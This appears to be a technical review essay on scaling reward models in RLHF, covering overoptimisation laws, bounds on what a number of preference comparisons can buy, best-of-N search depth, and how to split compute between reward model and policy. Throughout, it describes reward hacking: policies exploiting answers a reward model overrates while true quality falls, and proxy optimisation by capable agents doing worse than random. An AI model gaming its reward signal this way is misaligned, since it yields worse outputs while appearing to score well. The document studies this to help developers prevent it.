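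If the reward model can't represent what people want, buying more comparisons to train it is a waste past some point. Switching to DPO helps only if the policy can represent what the reward model can't, and it doesn't help when the problem is the Bradley–Terry model itself. Swamy and colleagues note that preferences pooled from many people can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can fit such a cycle, whether the scores come from a reward model or a policy.

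Even where the gap is large, more data should eventually make the reward model redundant, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. In the summarisation experiment, however, the advantage of using a reward model was about as large with all the comparisons as with a small fraction of them. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by software agents, but they did not test any such tasks.

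## How hard should the policy be optimised as the preference data grows?

After training a reward model, a developer has to decide how far to search for answers that it scores highly. Searching too little wastes the comparisons used to train the reward model, but searching too much turns up bad answers that it scores highly by mistake. The right amount of search should depend on the number of comparisons, because a reward model trained on more of them should make fewer mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI measured the damage from too much search in 2022, but a formula linking the right amount to the number of comparisons did not appear until September 2026.

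### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

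With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With N = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (At N = 30,000 it picked a pothole, which the gold model liked. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.)

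Two formulas describe the averages. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward is

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning respectively, with the starting policy's reward set to zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how soon the reward model's errors overtake them. Gao and colleagues found both forms by trial. They chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats from the start.

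Setting the derivatives to zero gives a best distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The second expression is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the best stopping point from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raise the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore justify much more optimisation.

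Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the policy learns to write longer answers even after the extra length has stopped helping.

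Larger reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every reward model size and only $\beta$ changed. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

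The number of comparisons gave a messier picture. More data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same data didn't help: four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

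Training the policy directly on the comparisons doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

### How much can M comparisons buy?

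Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the missing dependence on data from a very simple model. There is a large universe of possible answers, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability $p$, independently of the others. Labellers compare $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without knowing anything about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, provided that it stays within a divergence budget of $K$ nats. Its gain over the starting policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

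$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain once using the divergence budget and once using the data. For the divergence budget, note that the starting policy's choice has nothing to do with rewards, so its reward is one ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality limits how far a change of $K$ nats can raise the average of any quantity. For every positive number $t$, it gives

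$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This explains the square root in Gao and colleagues' formulas. Picking the best of $N$ answers gives a KL divergence of roughly $\log N$ nats from the original policy, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

For the data, the proof counts answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and about $2pM$ of these are relevant to a given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of the relevant answers that somebody compared, and the best of $k$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean. (The 1 inside the logarithm allows for a policy that falls back on an answer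 nobody compared when all the compared ones are poor.)

This argument would hold even if the labellers wrote down the exact reward of every answer. The bound therefore also holds with noisy labels, and Aouad and colleagues prove that it holds under the Bradley–Terry model too. It also applies to a policy trained directly on the comparisons, so we can't use it to judge whether a separate reward model is worth having.

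The paper constructs a dataset that comes close to the bound. It contains a comparison of every pair among $m = \lfloor\sqrt{2M}\rfloor$ answers, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random subset of the relevant answers, its size limited by $K$, and picks the highest-ranked one. With noisy labels, the fraction of comparisons that an answer wins replaces its rank, and the resulting loss vanishes as $m$ grows. When both the budget and the dataset are large, the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which for fixed $p$ is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

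### The rule for the divergence budget

The upper bound depends on the smaller of two terms, so raising $K$ above $\log(1+2pM)$ can't increase it, while keeping $K$ lower doesn't make full use of the labels. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like $\log(pM)$.

The table uses $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.05$, so one answer in twenty is relevant to any given prompt. It gives the $N$ at which best-of-$N$ has divergence $K = \log(1+2pM)$, using the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ for the divergence.

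| Comparisons, M | Divergence budget, K | Upper bound on the gain | Matching N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.11 | 2.87 | 165 |
| 6,000 | 6.40 | 3.58 | 1,633 |
| 30,000 | 8.01 | 4.00 | 8,157 |
| 300,000 | 10.31 | 4.54 | 81,550 |

Five hundred times as many comparisons raise the bound by 58% but multiply the number of samples per prompt by nearly five hundred, because $K$ is roughly the logarithm of N and also of the number of relevant compared answers. The matching N is about $e(1+2pM)$, which here is a little over a quarter of a sample per comparison.

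The paper doesn't work out what this implies for a budget. If the upper bound described the gain exactly, the best plan would make the bound's two terms equal whatever the prices, because money spent raising only the larger term would be wasted. Labels and samples per prompt would then grow in proportion. For a fixed number of prompts, labels would take a constant share of the budget as it grew. That share would depend on the price of a comparison, the price of a sample and the number of prompts.

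But the rule fixes $K$ only up to a constant factor, and $N$ is exponential in $K$. With 300,000 comparisons, the construction ranks 774 answers, of which about 39 are relevant to a prompt. Picking the best of 39 gains about 2.1 standard deviations, less than half the upper bound of 4.54, and the matching $N$ is about 104 rather than 81,550. If there is no better way to use the comparisons, $N$ grows only with the square root of $M$, and sampling takes a shrinking share of the budget. The theorem doesn't determine whether the right $N$ is closer to 104 or to 81,550.

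### Does the theorem predict overoptimisation?

Aouad and colleagues warn that a faster-growing $K$ risks overoptimisation, but overoptimisation doesn't occur in the setting of their theorem. Their proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's proxy reward equals its gold reward on average. Optimising such a proxy too far wastes compute but doesn't make the answers worse. Real reward models aren't this well calibrated on unusual answers.

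Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do prove that too much search can hurt. They take the reward model as given and assume only that its mean squared error on the base model's answers is $\varepsilon^2$. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $C$ is large when the base model rarely writes the answers that the good policy favours. The first term is the risk that no good answer turns up among the N samples. The second is the risk of picking an answer that the reward model badly overrates, which grows because a larger sample contains more rare answers. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

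The two terms balance when N is of order $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Under a stricter condition, where the good policy never gives any answer more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the base model, N needs to grow only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The table compares these results with the other rule by showing how the best N would change with 500 times as many comparisons. It assumes that the squared error falls in proportion to $1/M$, the usual rate when a statistical model has the right form.

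| Analysis | Growth of N | Multiple of N |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of Aouad and colleagues | $M$ | about 500 |
| Construction of Aouad and colleagues | $\sqrt{M}$ | 22 |
| Huang and colleagues, general case | $M^{1/3}$ | 8 |
| Huang and colleagues, stricter condition | $\log M$ | 2 |

The recommendations differ this much because the analyses rest on different assumptions about the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues recommend caution because they plan for the worst errors consistent with the average error, including large ones on rare answers. They also propose a sampling method that discounts high scores on answers the base model rarely writes. With its caution setting fixed, the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, so the developer doesn't need to find the right N in advance. Reaching the best possible guarantee takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, or $\sqrt{M}$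 under the same assumption about the error.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar selection problem for far more capable systems. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed proxy for outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless the proxy carries a great deal of information about the true reward. Each comparison label supplies at most one bit of that information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the bad outcome and still produces value, much as stopping at the right N does.

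### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested their law in a larger version of the 2022 set-up. The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series. The proxies started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers. The training data consisted of 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each proxy. They then fitted a curve of the form $a + b\,f(M)$ to the results at ten values of $M$ between 600 and 300,000.

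The table gives $R^2$, the fraction of the variation that each curve explains, for four of the ten settings. "Tilting" means reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the policy that ideal KL-penalised reinforcement learning would reach.

| Proxy and setting | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
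| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones on about a third of the pairs, but the gain still grew much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$.

The case for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. With exact labels, a statistical test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, but they give different predictions when extended to 30 million comparisons. The square-root form predicts a further gain equal to 59% of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, while the logarithmic form predicts 74%.

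The choice between them also depends on the shape of the reward distribution. The square root comes from the normal distribution's thin upper tail. If very good answers were more common and the tail were exponential, the reward of the best of $k$ draws would grow like $\log k$ instead. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold rewards for four prompts, and all four distributions had longer lower tails than upper tails. The good fit therefore doesn't depend on exactly normal rewards, but it doesn't confirm the theory's explanation either.

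The experiment also differs from the theory in other ways. Each answer in the training data appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, as in the theorem, the labels would identify only the better answer in each pair, and no policy could gain more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56 standard deviations, however many pairs there were. The test answers were also new, so labellers had compared none of them. A neural reward model can score such answers because it learns features that good answers share. The theorem represents all of this by $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylised measure of how well the data generalise across prompts.

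The number of prompts and the length of training also grew with the number of comparisons. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered a thousand. They made one pass over the data in batches of 600, so they updated the reward model once on the smallest dataset and 500 times on the largest. Some of the measured gain may come from more varied prompts or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes didn't help, which counts against longer training as the main cause, though they tested other models and used only a few thousand comparisons.

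The fitted curves describe the highest gold reward, not the N at which it occurred. They support the claim about how much reward the data makes achievable, but they test the rule for choosing $K$ only indirectly. With $p = 0.05$, the rule would go beyond the range of the search once $M$ passed about 30,000, calling for more than 8,192 samples.

### Reinforcement learning spends divergence differently

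The proportional growth of samples and labels is specific to best-of-N, which needs about $e^{K+1}$ samples per prompt to move $K$ nats from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in small steps, each beginning where the last one ended. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that pattern held, raising $K$ from 4.11 to 10.31 would take only about 58% more steps, whereas best-of-N would need nearly five hundred times as many samples.

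That figure can't serve as a training schedule for reinforcement learning, however, because Gao and colleagues found that both the rise and the fall in gold reward took far more KL divergence there than with best-of-N. A policy can change its phrasing in ways that don't affect reward but still increase the divergence. In the model, the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ holds for any policy, but reinforcement learning may fall well short of it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. When they compared the two methods by proxy reward instead, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak in gold reward.

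The path the policy takes during training matters as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several ways of loosening the KL penalty. One method periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy. Another kept the original reference and reduced the penalty on a schedule chosen so that, in theory, both methods had the same best policy at every stage. The schedule beat a fixed penalty, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. A single total for $K$, measured from the original model, doesn't capture this difference.

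Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and their tilting experiment only rewe

ighted answers that the starting model had already written. A trained policy can write answers that would almost never appear among 8,192 samples from the starting model, and a reward model is least reliable on those answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) develops error bounds that allow for this shift and separate the effects of prompts, rollouts per prompt and preference labels. These bounds could guide a budget for policy training, but they aren't a measured law.

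### A theorem in which the training share shrinks

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reaches a different conclusion about labels. It considers a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution rather than only the final answer, and uses it for best-of-N. The budget is

$$c_{\text{train}}\,T + c_{\text{infer}}\,C = B,$$

where $T$ is the number of solutions with labelled steps, $C$ is the amount of sampling, and the two $c$'s are prices. According to the theorem, the best share for training data is of order $n\ln n/B$, where $n$ is the number of steps in a solution. Multiplying by $B$ shows that spending on training data stays constant while all additional money goes to sampling. For solutions of 20 steps, and ignoring constant factors, training would take 60 units of the budget. That is 6% of a budget of 1,000 and 0.006%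 of a budget of a million.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that the reward model's error rate, $\varepsilon_v$, falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$. The other is that the chance of solving a problem follows

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 1 - \exp\!\big(-c\,C^{\,1-\varepsilon_v}\big).$$

Under this formula, errors in the reward model only slow down the search. Even with a mediocre reward model, success becomes nearly certain with enough samples, so a developer soon gains more from spending on samples than on labels. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the comparisons limit what sampling can achieve, however many samples are drawn. The disagreement over how to split the budget comes mostly from this difference.

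The success formula seems implausible when the developer samples many solutions per problem. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and a verifier that accepts or rejects each one is wrong 6% of the time. An accepted solution is then correct 94% of the time, however many solutions the developer samples. The formula instead predicts that success approaches 100%. Guo reports that the formula fits very well on standard reasoning problems, but the experiments used at most 64 samples per problem, which may be too few for overoptimisation to appear. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a general-purpose reward model first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew.

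The exact rate is doubtful too. The thesis gives no proof of the allocation theorem, and the two assumptions seem to lead to a different result. At the best split, an extra unit of money must do equally well on either side, so

$$\frac{-\varepsilon_v'(T)\,\ln C}{c_{\text{train}}} = \frac{1-\varepsilon_v(T)}{c_{\text{infer}}\,C}.$$

If $\varepsilon_v$ falls like $1/T$, its slope falls like $1/T^2$, and $T$ must grow like $\sqrt{C}$, up to logarithmic factors. The training share would still shrink, but in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$ rather than $1/B$, and spending on labels would keep rising. Guo states the theorem's rate only for long solutions and moderate budgets, where errors in the reward model are the main obstacle, and acknowledges that the error guarantee behind the theorem is vacuous for current models at practical dataset sizes. None of the thesis's experiments vary the budget split.

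A shrinking share of the budget for labels is therefore most plausible when answers are simply right or wrong and the reward model rarely accepts a wrong one. If the policy can keep finding answers that the reward model overrates, extra sampling stops helping until the developer collects more labels.

### What the rule assumes about labels and the base model

The rule assumes that labellers compare pairs fixed in advance. If each new pair could depend on earlier labels, and the labels were exact, 300,000 comparisons would be enough to rank more than 20,000 answers with a sorting algorithm, but only 774 by comparing every pair. Collecting labels in rounds may therefore bring the achievable gain much closer to the upper bound.

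Both experiments also used a model as the gold standard, and it differs from the people it represents. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may prefer answers that only appear to be what they wanted. The overoptimisation this causes can't be detected in Gao and colleagues' set-up, so a budget for $K$ tuned to a gold model could be too large when people judge the answers.

The most important assumption for redundancy is that all information about rewards comes from the $M$ comparisons. In the theorem, the starting policy distinguishes relevant answers from irrelevant ones but contains no information about which answers are good. A pretrained language model may already contain a fair amount. If it does, the policy can gain by choosing answers that nobody compared, and the limit of $\log(1+2pM)$ no longer holds. A developer who set the divergence budget from the number of comparisons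 alone would then stop optimising too early.

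## How large should the reward model be relative to the policy?

The bound from Aouad and colleagues limits how much a policy can gain from M comparisons, however well a developer uses them. Real reward models don't reach this limit, though larger ones usually get closer. But a larger reward model takes more compute to train and run, and that compute could go to a larger policy instead. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher gold reward, but they did not study how to divide a fixed total size between the reward model and the policy.

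Developers at first tended to keep the reward model small. In an October 2026 experiment, policies kept improving as the reward model grew well beyond the policy's size. That result may depend on where the labels came from, because extra size helped much less in other experiments with noisier or weaker labels.

### Early answers favoured a small reward model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained verifiers, which are reward models that estimate the chance that a solution is correct. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to write solutions to school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the known answer. At test time the verifier chose the best of 100 new solutions. With 6 billion parameters in each model, this slightly beat a fine-tuned model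 of 175 billion parameters that answered once, so the verifier was worth about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. (It wasn't cheaper per answer. Writing and scoring 100 solutions with two 6-billion-parameter models takes roughly seven times the compute of one solution from the large model.)

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse signs of a good solution rather than checking it thoroughly, in which case a small network would be enough.

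Verifiers didn't help when the training set was small. According to the paper, this is probably because a verifier with little data memorises the correct answers before it learns what correct reasoning looks like. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that size can partly make up for limited data, although the larger verifiers also judged solutions from larger generators.

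For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even when the policy had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives two reasons. The smaller reward model saved a lot of compute, and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as the starting point for PPO's value network. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show whether a larger reward model would have produced a better policy.

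Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Does RLHF Scale?* by training a 9-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. They used PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which replaces PPO's value network with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt). The table gives the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Before this training, the policy scored 50.7.

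| Algorithm | Answers sampled per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

With both algorithms, the larger reward model with 4 answers per prompt did better than the smaller one with 16, but only by about half a point. The larger model's setup probably also took less compute during policy training, since scoring 4 answers with 32 billion parameters takes a little less than scoring 16 with 9 billion, and the policy generates and learns from a quarter as many answers.

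The larger reward model helped consistently on reasoning tasks but not elsewhere. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the preference labels. Labels for mathematics and code, by contrast, recorded whether an answer was correct.

They also found that, with a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the smaller reward model's size can't fully explain the drop. A larger policy starts with better answers and may have less room to improve, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes.

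### Reward models larger than the policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy over a wider range. Its generative reward models write a verdict as text instead of producing a score. The task was writing short stories, which no program can check.

The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these labels, in two versions. The answer-only version outputs only A or B and was trained to imitate the gold verdicts. The thinking version writes out its reasoning first and was trained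 with GRPO, which rewarded it for reaching the gold verdict.

The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and learned by online DPO. At each step the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the reward model compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts did not cancel out, the policy took a DPO step towards the preferred story. Every ten steps the researchers saved a sample of the policy's stories for the gold model to compare, and they computed Elo ratings from those comparisons. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

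The table gives the average of each run's five highest ratings. (The figure of 1,326 comes from subtracting the reported gap between the two versions.)

| Policy | Reward model | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

A 4-billion-parameter policy learned more from a 14-billion-parameter answer-only reward model than from one its own size. The gain was 163 points, enough to win about 72% of comparisons. So a reward model doesn't stop being useful once it is as large as the policy. Raychev and colleagues caution that parameter counts alone can't show that judging stories is harder than writing them.

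The thinking reward models also improved with size, but less steadily, and the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Each row comes from a single training run per version, so differences of a few dozen points may be due to chance.

In the rows with 12 billion total parameters, the best split depends on the type of reward model. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reward model beat the reverse arrangement by 132 points when the reward model gave only an answer, but the reverse arrangement did better by 86 points when the reward model was a thinking one. The two arrangements use different amounts of compute despite their equal parameter totals, especially when the reward model writes out its reasoning for every verdict.

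The reversal may arise partly because larger policies stop improving earlier in training. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking reward model, the two smallest policies reached their highest gold ratings near the end of the roughly 460-step run, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A larger policy may find the reward model's mistakes sooner. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' runs, in which policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, if larger policies move further at each step.

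All of these comparisons used a DPO penalty of $\beta = 0.02$. In a separate test with an answer-only reward model, the peak gold rating rose from below 400 at $\beta = 0.1$ to above 1,100 at $\beta = 0.002$, the lowest value tried. The penalty in the size comparison was therefore probably too high. A lower penalty would let the policies move further from the reference model and rely more on the reward model, which could make the reward model's size matter more. The experiment didn't vary size and penalty together.

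### How much came from training the reward model?

Raychev and colleagues also prompted the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which had no training on story comparisons, to act as judges. The policy was the same size. They fitted these ratings separately, so the numbers can't be compared with those in the table above.

Under answer-only judging, the policy's gold rating peaked at 961 with a trained reward model and at 476 with an untrained one. That 485-point gap corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons, and the policy with the trained reward model led throughout the run. Both reward models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

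With thinking, training the reward model raised the policy's peak gold rating from 542 to 803. By step 460, however, the policy with the trained reward model had fallen to 501, while the one with the prompted judge stood at 542. This reversal is weak evidence for either side, because ten steps earlier the policy with the trained reward model had led by 577 to 414. Its decline from the peak is clearer. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell by about 300 points, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation.

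This comparison comes close to measuring the reward model's marginal value, but it doesn't hold total cost equal, since the savings from using a prompted judge were not spent on a larger judge. The test also favours the trained reward models because they learned from the same gold model that later rated the policies.

### A more accurate judge can train a worse policy

A developer who chose between reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, a natural test when comparing sizes, would usually have picked the wrong version in this experiment. Thinking reward models agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only ones at every size, but answer-only reward models produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched pairs of runs. The exception was the pair with the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters), where the thinking reward model led 1,048 to 1,013. Across all eight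 pairs, answer-only reward models led by an average of 126 points, and in five pairs the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero.

Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even between checkpoints of the same reward model. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking reward model at several stages of its training and used each checkpoint to train a policy. The step-250 checkpoint agreed with the gold standard on 79.2% of held-out pairs and the step-300 checkpoint on 82.3%, but the step-250 checkpoint trained the better policy.

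A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the log-odds that the policy gives to the better story over the worse one, minus the same log-odds under the starting model. If $\ell_+$ is the DPO loss with the right label on the pair and $\ell_-$ the loss with the wrong one, then

$$\nabla \ell_- - \nabla \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla \Delta.$$

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on $\nabla\Delta$, which differs from pair to pair, so two reward models that make the same number of mistakes can push the policy in quite different directions. The held-out test also uses human-written stories, whereas during training the reward model judges the policy's stories, which change as the policy learns.

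Raychev and colleagues offer another possible reason. GRPO rewards a thinking model for the right verdict, whatever reasoning led to it, so the model may learn reasoning that works on the training stories but fails on unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, policies trained with thinking reward models lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. But the two kinds of reward model were also trained by different methods, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the reasoning itself was at fault.

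It is also unclear whether the answer-only policies really wrote better stories, because the gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and might share the preferences of the answer-only reward models. When a different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from each side, it chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. With both models at 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories opened with the same line, which a judge who sees one pair at a time cannot notice.

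### A worked example with a constant share

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the average of the five best ratings from their 16 combinations of policy size, reward-model size and judging format. For answer-only reward models it comes to

$$E = \text{constant} + 176\,\log_2 P + 136\,\log_2 R,$$

where $E$ is the gold Elo rating, $P$ is the size of the policy and $R$ the size of the reward model. Doubling the policy adds 176 points and doubling the reward model adds 136. They say explicitly that this isn't a rule for allocating compute. The split that follows is a back-of-the-envelope calculation from their fit, not one of their findings.

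Suppose that each model's cost is proportional to its size, at the same price per parameter, so the budget fixes the total $S = P + R$. At the best split, one more parameter must add as much to the rating in the policy as in the reward model, which gives

$$\frac{176}{P} = \frac{136}{R}, \qquad \frac{P}{S} = \frac{176}{176+136} \approx 56\%.$$

The reward model gets the other 44%. With 12 billion parameters to divide, the policy would have 6.8 billion and the reward model 5.2 billion. With a hundred times the budget, both would be a hundred times as large. The share stays the same because, in the formula, every doubling of a model's size adds the same number of points, however large the model is. For thinking reward models, the fitted gains are 119 and 116 points, so the split is almost even.

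Performance also changes very little near the optimum. By the same formula, an even split would lose only 4 points, and giving 80% to the policy would lose 64. The formula's typical error on the data it was fitted to is 51 points, so the runs can't show whether giving the policy 56% is better than giving it 50%, and they are only modest evidence against 80%.

The result would change most if either model stopped becoming more useful beyond some size. If reward models stopped improving at 8 billion parameters, every parameter beyond a total of about 18 billion should go to the policy. The reward model's share would then be 8% of a total of 100 billion and 0.8% of a trillion. InstructGPT's reward model had about 3% of the combined parameters. If the formula held at that scale, that split would be about 370 points worse than the best one, but no reward model in the experiment had more than 14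 billion parameters.

The share could also change if the value of a larger reward model depended on the size of the policy. The experiment can't test this, because at least one of the two models had 4 billion parameters in every run. No run paired a 14-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter policy, for example. If each model made the other more useful, the formula would need an extra term proportional to $\log_2 P \,\log_2 R$, and the best split would move towards an even one as the budget grew.

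A parameter in the policy may well cost more than one in the reward model, since the policy has to write and learn from answers that the reward model only reads. If it costs twice as much, the policy should still get 56% of the budget and the reward model 44%, but the reward model should now have about one and a half times as many parameters as the policy. This split changes when cost isn't proportional to size. If the policy's cost grew with the square of its size, because a larger policy also trained on more data, and the reward model's cost stayed proportional, the policy's best share would be 39%.

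### When a larger reward model runs out of labels

The formula also doesn't account for the number of labels. All the reward models in the size comparison used the same set of about 21,800 labelled pairs, so the fit can't show whether a larger reward model needs more pairs. If it does, a developer who enlarges the reward model without buying more labels should eventually stop seeing gains.

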